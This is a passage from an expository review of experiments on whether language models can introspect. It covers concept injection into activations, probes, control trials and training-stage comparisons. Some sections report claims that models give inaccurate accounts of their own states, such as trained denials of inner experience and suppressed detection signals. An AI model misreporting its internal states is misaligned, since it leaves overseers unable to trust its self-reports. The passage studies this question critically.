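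Singh and colleagues' classifiers did slightly better, at 50% and 55%, when given only the two names "France" and "Rome". The researchers suspect that the names indicate how well known the subject is, which affects how firmly a model holds to what it has learned. However, they trained the classifiers on far more than 30 examples, so the comparison shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that the model used it.

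Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also inserted a vector for the false belief into the model's activations without changing the text. The model's reports changed accordingly, which the text alone cannot explain. Singh and colleagues reply that the vector may have altered the model's representation of "Rome", and that the model then calculated its answer from it as usual. In that case, the activations affected the report without the model monitoring its beliefs.

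### Controlling activations while the words stay the same

Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could shift their activations towards a given label when asked. A model can do this just by writing a kind or an unkind sentence. In another version, they replaced the model's reply with fixed text, but the activations could still reflect what the model had been about to write.

In September 2026, Aoki and colleagues published a test that avoids both problems. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, gave it a score after each turn, and told it to make the score as high as possible. The score came from a probe on the model's activations. It might, for example, reward activations that looked more positive in tone, but the model was never told what the score rewarded. People do something similar in neurofeedback experiments when they learn to enlarge a circle on a screen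 without knowing which pattern of brain activity controls it.

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models on tone, morality and truth. They compared sessions that rewarded a shift in one direction with sessions that rewarded the opposite shift. For each, they looked at the probe's output and at how the model classified the sentence when asked. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but it was always small. Results varied a lot between models, with Qwen3-8B producing 19 of the significant results and the larger Qwen3-32B only 6.

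Even the significant results may not mean that the model controlled its activations. In the sessions on tone, the activations became more positive over time whatever the researchers rewarded, even when the scores were random. This drift would raise the scores when the researchers rewarded positive activations and lower them when they rewarded negative ones. Because rising scores are good news in this game, they could make the activations still more positive even if the model made no effort to control them. That might help explain why more than half of the significant results came from the tests of tone.

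The failures don't prove that models lack access to their activations, because changing a state on purpose is harder than detecting it, and the models had only 50 attempts to learn what the score meant.

### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had a small Llama model hold 40 conversations about everyday subjects such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested or focused it was, without training it to do this or showing it examples. They compared the ratings with probes that measured the corresponding directions in its activations before the question.

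When the model gave its most likely answer, it repeated the same few numbers and the ratings were almost useless. The researchers then calculated an average rating from the probabilities of all ten digits. If a model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its most likely answer is 7 but its average rating is 7.4. These averages tracked the probes fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. A test that looks only at the model's words can therefore miss information in its output probabilities.

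The conversation could explain much of the correlation, since a cheerful exchange may lead to both "happy" activations and a high rating. To rule this out, Martorell and Bianchi changed the activations directly, and the ratings moved in the expected direction. This shows that the ratings depend on the activations, but it is less clear that the model was reporting on them. Activations that make a model write more cheerfully would probably also make it choose a higher rating. The rating may therefore be like saying "ouch" when pinched, which expresses pain but doesn't describe it.

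### Why questions alone cannot isolate an internal state

Researchers can isolate the noise inside a person by repeating trials of equal difficulty. This does not work with a language model, because the model normally computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text. Randomness enters only when a program picks the next token, and that token then becomes part of the text. Researchers who just ask questions can therefore change a model's internal state only by changing what it reads, so a change in its report may come from the new text rather than from introspection.

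Comparisons with an observer partly solve this problem by showing that the text and the available training examples were not enough for that particular observer to match the model. They cannot show how the model reached its answer, because a network that inspects its own states and one that merely uses them could give identical answers to every question.

Researchers can ask a model the same question after fine-tuning it, as Binder and Plunkett did, but fine-tuning may directly change the model's self-descriptions as well as its behavior. A more precise approach is to keep the text and weights fixed, change the activations, and test whether the model detects the change.

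## Experiments that plant a concept in a model's activations

In 2025, Lindsey devised a test of introspection called concept injection, which changes a model's activations but not its input. A researcher adds a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, to the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the researcher chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be, whereas psychologists seldom know this about a person's thoughts. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the procedure to neurosurgery.

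### How to inject a concept

To obtain a vector for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply. Lindsey did the same for many other words and subtracted their average. Anything the prompts had in common, such as being requests, largely cancels out, and what remains mostly represents bread. Lindsey then added this vector to the residual stream while the model answered a different prompt:

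*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activation vector at the chosen layer, *v* is the concept vector, and *α* sets the strength of the injection. Researchers had already used the same technique, called steering, to make models talk about a chosen subject.

In the main experiment, the user tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and that they do so on only some trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies.

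The prompt is the same whether or not Lindsey injects a concept, so nobody who reads only the prompt could answer correctly more often than by chance. Singh and colleagues criticize other aspects of the experiment but accept that it tests privileged access. However, researchers know only approximately what they injected, because a vector they label "bread" may also carry other meanings for the model.

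### What Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it had detected a thought, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" can infer the injection from its own text. In one trial that did not count, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

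Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the most effective layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, the models never claimed to detect one, so the true false alarm rate is probably below 3%.

A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials are injected, and the model says "yes" on 20% of those and never on the others, a "yes" raises the chance of an injection from 50% to 100%, while a "no" lowers it only to 44%.

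Some of the failures show that a state can affect a model's words without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections overwhelmed the model, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

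Several simpler explanations for the successes seemed possible, and Lindsey tested some of them:

- The injection might make the model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often.
- The model might claim to detect a thought because this gives it an excuse to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which provides the same opportunity either way. The success rate was 18%, about the same as before.
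- Any large disturbance might produce the same result. Random vectors had an effect only when they were much larger than the usual concept vectors, and then in just 9 of 100 trials.

The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers hinted at the right concept. Even successful replies contain many claims that nobody has checked. A model may add that the thought feels intense or that it appreciates the thought, but Lindsey's experiment supports only the claims that a concept was injected and which concept it was.

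Lindsey also tested whether an injection works like extra text. The model read an unrelated sentence while Lindsey injected a word at the same positions. In one version the user asked the model which word it was thinking about, and in another the user asked it to repeat the sentence. All the models did both tasks better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. They had evidently not mistaken the injected word for part of the sentence. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since different attention heads can retrieve words and more abstract content from the same position.

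### Words put in the model's mouth

Developers and users can write part of an assistant's reply themselves and have the model continue from there. Lindsey used this to test whether a model checks its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When then asked whether it meant to say that, the model normally said the word was an accident.

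Lindsey then injected the bread vector into the activations at the earlier sentence, before the inserted answer. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. This resembles choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choosing a photograph they never chose. Injecting a vector for some other word did not have the same effect, nor did injecting the bread vector after the inserted answer. The model was apparently comparing the answer with something stored at the earlier positions.

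Lindsey calls the stored content a prior "intention", but it could also be a changed reading of the sentence. If the injection makes the sentence seem related to bread, "bread" becomes a reasonable answer to the question, and the model can accept it without using any record of what it was about to say. Lindsey acknowledges that a model could refer to anything between the raw input and a fully formed prediction. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, which doesn't decide between these possibilities. The best layer in the main experiment was different, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

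### Thinking about aquariums on request

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activations moved towards the aquarium vector. They moved less when models were told *not* to think about aquariums, but usually still more than they did towards the vectors for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative way, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had little or no such effect.

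In the older Claude 3 models, the concept was still present in the final layer, where it could affect the next word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the normal level by that layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to write about them.

All the models could do this to some extent, and the older ones often showed a larger difference between the two instructions. Lindsey says this control may not require introspection. A model that follows instructions about what to discuss needs some way of marking a topic as important, and "think about aquariums" could trigger the same process. Control over a state is therefore weak evidence that the model can report it.

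### A signal that weakens before the output

Lindsey's injection continues while the model answers, so it can directly influence the words of the reply. *Latent Introspection*, by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, rules this out. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, including a reply they had written in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The injection could affect the answer only through the keys and values cached for the earlier text.

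The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of sampling replies, which let them detect very small changes. When the prompt gave a plain description of the experiment, the average probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added to the prompt a document that explained how information can travel from earlier positions to later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

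The false-alarm rate hardly changed, so the document did not simply make the model more agreeable. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect, and injections did not change the answers to easy factual questions. But injections raised the probability of "yes" by as much as 25.8 percentage points on questions the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several versions of the prompt, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections shifting any answer the model is unsure of.

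To see where the signal arose, the researchers used the logit lens to read the probability of "yes" from each layer. Signs of detection first appeared around layer 48, several layers after the injection. The probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore answer "no" even when its earlier layers contain a signal that would have supported "yes".

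The researchers suggest three reasons for this drop. Post-training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, the pretraining text may contain few AI systems that make such claims, or the model may answer "no" by default when a question is strange. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Other researchers traced a circuit behind the detection of planted concepts in another open model and did not find the ability in base models, which favors the first explanation.

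### How much depends on the prompt

The same document had very different effects on different models. The researchers measured accuracy as the average of the success rates on injected and control trials, so guessing gives 50%. With the document, the Qwen model succeeded on 39.9% of injected trials and 99.2% of control trials, for an accuracy of about 70%.

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
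|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama's 37.9% is worse than guessing. When Llama had the document in its prompt, an injection made it less inclined to say "yes", which was the correct answer. A model that detected injections and only needed encouragement to report them should have shown the opposite effect.

The smaller Qwen model did better when asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" than when given an accurate description of the experiment. Its accuracy was 68% with the vague question alone and 84% when the researchers added meaningless filler text of the same length as the description. A false description, in which the researchers had fine-tuned the weights, worked about as well as the true one. The model was apparently sensitive to the intervention but unable to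 tell what kind it was.

A model can succeed on the vague question without registering that anyone intervened. If an injection makes "death" prominent in the activations, the model can simply say that something is salient. *Latent Introspection* accepts this point and claims only that models can report interventions, not that they monitor themselves in the second-order sense.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

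Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detecting an injection and naming the concept separately, whereas Lindsey had scored them together. They repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most effective layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect anything on control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

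When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. These guesses have little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, and it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have been related to it, as when someone who cannot quite recall "violin" says "cello".

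Lederman and Mahowald found further evidence that the two abilities are separate:

- They replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", so that the word was visible in the conversation. At the layers where this helped Qwen most, correct names rose from 6.1% to 23.8% and detections from 22.7% to 34.1%. There were still no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but at the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
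- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply. Correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, and often well after Qwen had said that it detected something.

The simplest explanation is that the model detects a disturbance early and then has to come up with a concept. At first it tends to write "apple", but continued injection may eventually make it write "bread", as steering would in any conversation. Lindsey also regards detection as the more interesting part, since a steered model that has begun discussing an injected thought will naturally mention the concept.

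A result in *Latent Introspection* seems to contradict this. The researchers gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They removed the vector before Qwen answered and shuffled the list repeatedly, so a general tendency to write "death" could not produce the right digit. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, which is how much knowing the choice reduces uncertainty about the concept. A perfect score is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. In the best condition, the choices at layer 62 carried 1.66 bits. Qwen identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

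Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist. A trace of "death" in the cached values could make the matching item on the list stand out, even if the model does not detect the injection itself. *Latent Introspection* also accepts this. Its results support the reply, since identification was best with a prompt for which detection was no better than chance. Across prompts, the smaller Qwen model tended to do better at identification when it did better at detection, but neither of the two larger models showed a clear correlation.

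### False reports about hands and cows

Lindsey's control for a general tendency to say "yes" used questions that had nothing to do with injection. Lederman and Mahowald added questions much closer to the real one. They asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

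At many layers, an injection made the models answer "yes" about another model as often as about themselves. Their apparent self-reports there are probably just a tendency to answer "yes" to this kind of question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where the models answered "yes" more often about themselves. Even at those layers, with one combination of layer and injection strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands and agreed about the cow in 16.3%.

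These rates were always lower than the rate for the real question at the same layers, so they don't fully account for it. But they reduce how much of the 53.9% should count as evidence of introspection. If nearly a third of steered replies include a claim to have hands, a similar share of the claims to have detected a thought may have the same cause. Lindsey's published experiments on Claude do not include control questions this close to the real one.

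### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues asked what a model detects when it succeeds. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so no success rate can show which one the model's answer reflects. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. The text may put the model in an unusual state, but the researchers do not alter its activations directly.

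Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, both models also labeled many gaslight trials as injections. When the choices were a manipulated prompt, altered activations or no intervention, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen strongly favored no intervention. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the two-choice test but also failed the three-choice one. None of the prompt versions that worked with two choices worked with three.

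Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to irregularities in general and that their reports do not track interventions on their activations. This seems right for the models they tested, but they could not test Claude because outsiders cannot change its activations. Their results also depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention in their experiment, but in *Latent Introspection* it scored between 79% and 94% when the prompt included any of several background documents.

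The failure's implications for introspection are less clear. Prompting a model to be obsessed with bread makes bread prominent in its activations, so a model that then reports an unusual thought about bread could be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. People often know that a tune is running through their head without knowing what put it there. Singh and colleagues note in a footnote that a genuine monitor could likewise represent what is in its states without representing where it came from. They add that a model could pass the three-way test without any self-monitoring if injections left a recognizable signature. The gaslight trials therefore count against the claim that models can detect steering as such, but they are weaker evidence on whether models can report their states.

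### Replications across open models

By late 2026, there were positive and negative results for many models, prompts and layers. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. It also examined how correct answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states, which seems to come from how they identify as AIs. This habit could hide a real ability. It could also make a model look more accurate than it is, since a model that always denies having thoughts never reports a planted concept when there is none.

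Shiller calls the picture "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. This weakens the case for introspection but does not rule it out. The models that seem most likely to introspect belong to companies such as Anthropic, and only people with special access can inject concepts into them. Shiller argues that researchers with that access now have to show that their models differ from open models.

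Shiller's argument explicitly starts from the view that we should not assume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who thinks that training often rewards some self-monitoring could accept all of Shiller's replications and still give more weight to the unexplained part of the effect. But they too have reason to want the stricter controls run on Claude. A 20% success rate with no false alarms looked impressive when the alternative explanation was a model that answers "yes" to everything, but it looks less impressive now that open models with similar or better scores have turned out to make false claims about hands and to confuse prompts with injections.

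### Detecting an anomaly or being aware of a state

The remaining dispute is about what the detection signal represents. It may be the output of an anomaly detector, as Lindsey has proposed. Such a detector would have to account for context, since a pattern that is normal in a conversation about baking would be out of place in one about tax law. It may also cover only some activation directions, since Opus 4.1 was better at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than other kinds of words.

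Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call such a mechanism introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone really does detect that something has happened but invents the story about what it was. Singh and colleagues object that a model can respond to irregularity without second-order computation.

Separating the different claims a model makes in its reports resolves part of the disagreement. "Something about my processing is unusual" can be true on an injected trial, and the unusual activations can cause the model to say it, so it could satisfy the working definition of introspection. A dizzy person can similarly report feeling dizzy without knowing whether the cause is an ear infection or the motion of a boat. "Someone injected a thought" is a stronger claim, and the gaslight trials suggest that the open models have no good basis for it. "The thought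 is about bread" is often correct only because steering eventually makes the model say "bread".

Even the modest report is open to question, because the signal might represent something strange about the conversation rather than about the model's own state. A model with either kind of signal would say "yes" if its only other option were to say that nothing happened, so the experiments do not settle whether models meet Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation.

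Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by injecting a concept that already fits the context, such as "bread" during a conversation about baking. An anomaly detector should respond weakly or not at all, while a mechanism that tracks which concepts are active should respond about as well as it does to a concept that doesn't fit. Researchers could also find the signal inside the network and test whether the model uses it for anything besides answering questions about injected thoughts.

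A model that can detect injected concepts may still be unable to introspect on its naturally occurring activations. It may have only an anomaly detector, which would treat most of those activations as normal. In a post about *Latent Introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write that if models can detect injected concepts, it stands to reason that they can access their naturally occurring activations too. That inference would hold if models detected injections by inspecting their activations in general.

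### Why the training objective does not decide the outcome

Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary training. If an injection produces activations that no text would produce, the loss does not constrain how the network responds, just as it does not constrain behavior in contexts that never occur.

Training on injections therefore cannot explain why some models succeed. Lindsey concludes that the mechanism must have developed for another purpose and suggests a few candidates. One is tracking whether each token was likely given the text before it. This helps with prediction because a text that has been surprising so far, such as a badly scanned document or a list of random names, will probably stay surprising. A network can estimate how surprising a token was by comparing it with the prediction prepared at the previous position, which is available through attention. The experiments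 with inserted words suggest that some Claude models make roughly this comparison.

If so, next-token prediction could reward a simple check of the network's earlier states, even on text that other people wrote. The check would be a prediction error, like those in predictive processing. But the loss would reward the check only for improving predictions, so it would not teach the model to describe the result or to apply the check to the middle of its processing, where Lindsey injects concepts.

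Lindsey also suggests that models learn to represent the thoughts of characters in stories and conversations, and to report those thoughts when a character describes them. A model could use the same mechanism when the assistant is asked about its own thoughts. It would then treat an injected "bread" concept as one of the assistant's thoughts, because it models the assistant as another character.

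Next-token training does not directly teach a model to detect injected concepts, which also limits what its failures to detect them can show about introspection. A model that misses 80% of injections may do so because they are unlike anything it has processed before, and it might do better with states that occur naturally, such as a failure of recall. Injection experiments can establish that a model's report depends on its activations, but they are a poor guide to which of its own states next-token training has rewarded it for tracking.

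## Which stage of training produces accurate self-reports

An injection experiment on a finished assistant cannot show which part of its training made the result possible. But some developers publish copies of a model saved after each stage of training, so researchers can run the same experiment on every copy. Macar and colleagues did this with open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They also repeated single stages of training themselves, changing one thing at a time.

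### Base models and assistants

Macar and colleagues used concept injection and told the model that half of the trials would include an injected thought. Another language model then judged whether each reply contained a claim of noticing one.

The assistant version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. The base version claimed to detect one in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had taken place. This is perhaps because a base model continues documents, and "yes" is a natural next line after a scientist in the document announces that they can put thoughts into an AI's mind.

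Post-training must have done more than make Gemma cautious. If it had only made "yes" rarer, true and false detections would have fallen together.

Gemma's developers published only the first and last versions of the model, but OLMo-3.1-32B's developers also published the versions in between. Macar and colleagues tested the OLMo versions on Lindsey's original 50 concepts. They scored each version by its rate of true detections minus its rate of false detections, so a model that guesses scores 0. OLMo scored −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was also the first to make almost no false claims.

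The negative score is odd because a model that ignored injections would score 0. One possible reason is that the judge counted incoherent replies as "no". Strong injections make replies incoherent, so they could turn a model's usual "yes" into a "no" even if the model detected nothing. The same rule may also make base models appear slightly less capable than they are.

### One set of answers, two losses

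The two stages of OLMo's training used different texts and different losses. To separate the effects of text and loss, Macar and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned version and trained it on the same 5,000 preference pairs with a different loss each time. The pairs came from OLMo's general training data and were unrelated to injected thoughts.

For each pair, DPO computes

−log σ(*β* [log *p*(accepted)/*p*₀(accepted) − log *p*(rejected)/*p*₀(rejected)])

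Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With *β* at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. It stays there if training raises the log probability of both answers by 5, but falls to 0.31 if training raises the log probability of the accepted answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answer would reward both changes equally, because its loss ignores the rejected answer.

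| Further training of OLMo | True minus false detections (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the comparison to *p*₀ | +12.8 |
| DPO with accepted and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
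| DPO with accepted and rejected reversed | −21.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO gave opposite results with the same accepted answers and the same starting point. The difference came from DPO's contrast between accepted and rejected answers, and training had to favor the accepted ones. DPO also worked when applied to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first (+8.4).

The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Macar and colleagues sorted the pairs into eight areas, such as code, science and safety. Scores ranged from +8.3 to +14.2 when they left out one area, and from +3.8 to +14.9 when they trained the model on only one. Even training on mathematics pairs alone gave +7.8.

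DPO does not always work, though. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base version of Gemma, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's assistant. With *β* at 0.1, the value that worked best for OLMo, Gemma scored −4.9. Google's post-training probably includes something else that raises the score.

DPO also barely improved OLMo's ability to name the injected concept. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in 7.0% of injected trials after DPO, compared with 4.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model no longer claiming to detect injected concepts when there were none.

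### How an injection switches off "No"

Macar and colleagues then traced how the Gemma assistant detects an injection made in layer 37 of 62. The most important component was the perceptron in layer 45. Replacing its output with the output from trials without an injection cut detections from 39.0% to 24.2%. To study such perceptrons, they used transcoders, which break a perceptron's output into many features, each of which ideally responds to a recognizable kind of text.

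They found two groups of features. "Gates", in layers 45 to 61, make the model more likely to answer "No". The most influential gate also responds to ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" together suppress the gates. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and each becomes more active as the activations move in one particular direction. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections.

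Without an injection, the gates are active and Gemma says "No". An injection activates evidence carriers, which quiet the gates, and Gemma can then say "Yes". Several interventions support this account:

- Restoring 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detections from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- Copying the gates' activity from injected trials into trials without an injection made Gemma claim a detection in up to 25.1% of them.
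- Turning off the evidence carriers during an injection roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.
- Turning off the 200 features that most favored "Yes" made no clear difference.

The circuit evidently responds to disturbances in many directions, as an anomaly detector should. A simpler explanation for the model's detections would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes it say "yes". To test this, the researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If a single direction were responsible, the model could detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

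Models do not detect all disturbances equally well. Gemma detected garlic in every trial but never detected irony, silk or mirrors, and it generally did best with vivid, concrete things. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so two models can both pass the test while being better at detecting different disturbances.

The gates may also be a reason for caution. If they are general-purpose "no" features, an injection that suppresses them should make the model more likely to accept other claims it would normally deny. Lederman and Mahowald found this effect in injected models, which claimed to have hands.

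### What pretraining may have supplied

These results partly support the skeptic. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, and it failed even when the researchers used the answers that worked in DPO. On this evidence, training on ordinary text with the next-token loss does not teach a model to report injections accurately.

But pretraining had probably already produced features that respond to unusual activations, and DPO changed how they affect the answer rather than building a detector from nothing. The 5,000 preference pairs were about mathematics or code, and none of them rewarded the model for noticing anything about its activations. The model also writes nothing during DPO, so it cannot have learned from the effects of its own words. The J-space may be a similar case, since it exists before post-training but holds different contents afterwards.

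Macar and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that post-training develops the mechanism rather than merely bringing out an existing one. The main gate is normally active and goes quiet during injections, but this pattern is much weaker in base Gemma, and no single layer of the base model is important for its answers.

This is good evidence about the gates, although strong gates would be surprising in a model that answers "yes" in 42% of ordinary trials, since it has no firm "No" to switch off. The result is weaker evidence about the evidence carriers, which do the sensing. The transcoders were also trained on the assistant version, so they may describe the base model's features less well. Pretraining could have produced the sensing, and post-training could have added the default "No".

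A base model may contain information about its internal states that it does not report in its output. *Latent Introspection* found this gap in a Qwen assistant, which denied that concepts had been injected even when its later layers showed signs of detecting them. In a base model, the gap could instead arise because "I" refers to a character in the text rather than the model.

To settle this, researchers would have to find features in the base model that respond to many different injections, then check whether DPO connects those same features to the answer. Training a probe on the base model would not be enough, because the injected vector is itself part of the activations, so a probe could find it even if the network did not detect the injection.

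It is also unclear what DPO teaches, and Macar and colleagues say they did not identify the mechanism behind the change. A plausible guess is that accepted answers contain fewer invented claims than rejected ones, so training on the contrast teaches a model not to assert things without grounds. This would explain why shuffling the pairs removes the benefit and reversing them makes the model worse than before.

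Even after post-training, some settings can lead the model to make up detections again. The Gemma assistant still detected injections, though less often, when the "user" had to report them or when the text had no speaker labels. But it reported injections that had not happened when Macar and colleagues asked it to write a scene about an AI describing its internal state, or presented the conversation as one between characters called Alice and Bob.

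### Predicting the first word of an answer

In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning appeared to teach a model something about itself. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 ordinary questions with words chosen at random from a set of 50. They then gave it the same questions and asked, "What will my first word likely be?" The training included no such questions, yet the model became better at naming the right word. It also improved in a version where the random word came second and the researchers asked for the second word.

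The researchers allowed the model to output only those 50 words, so a model that ignored the question about itself and just began its answer would still be right. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a property of the answer, such as its second letter. The second-word version is a little harder to pass by accident, but a model could still pass by linking each question to its random word, since it could output no other words.

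Naphade and colleagues describe the result as a learned association and suggest that it could explain introspective abilities in current models. A good control would be to ask Qwen what another model's first word will be. If Qwen gave the same word, the question's reference to Qwen itself would make no difference to the answer. The experiment shows that the next-token loss can make a model's self-predictions more accurate, but not that those predictions use any information about the model's own state. It doesn't conflict with the OLMo results, because naming a word that training has associated with a question is very different from detecting a change in activations.

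### Models that deny having inner states

Post-training can also teach a model what to say about itself regardless of its internal state. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences, using 4,595 conversations. In each conversation, the model was asked to choose a writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, respond to it, and then answer a survey about what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations, and in 18.0% they denied inner experience when answering the survey.

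Denial rates varied widely between models. Of the 115 models, 84 denied having preferences in at most 25% of conversations and denied having experience in at most 25%. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied each in 82% to 95% of conversations. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations and experience in 85%, while Kimi K2.5 denied them in 2.5% and 100%.

DeTure regards the denials as trained misrepresentation and argues that a model taught to misreport its own states cannot be trusted about its intentions either. The data do not establish misrepresentation. A model could have preferences without experiences, so GPT-5.1's answers may be consistent, and the study has no independent measure of the states that the models deny. The study also assumes, without comparing base models with assistants, that post-training causes the denials. That is probably right, since companies pretrain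 on broadly similar text and their models still differ this much.

A model's habit of denial can also hide signals that it does have. Macar and colleagues found that weakening this habit generally raises the detection of injected concepts. Post-training can therefore make a model's reports of injections more accurate while also teaching it to dismiss questions about its internal states.

### Training for accurate self-reports

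Developers could instead reward accurate self-reports directly. Perez and Long proposed this in 2023, in the hope of eventually learning whether AI systems have morally significant states. Researchers would train a model on many questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as how accurate it is on a topic or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. They would then test it on whole categories of question left out of the training. If it did well, they would have some reason to take seriously its answers about pain or desire, which nobody can check.

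A model might still answer the new questions from what it has read or from what human raters liked. Perez and Long therefore suggest training a second copy on similar questions that require no introspection, such as how accurate people are on a test. If the first copy is more likely than the second to say it has desires, the difference estimates how much introspection contributed. Binder and colleagues, including Perez and Long, later trained models to predict their own behavior.

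This training changes the model, so explanations collected beforehand may describe behavior the model no longer shows. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this problem matters less than one would expect.

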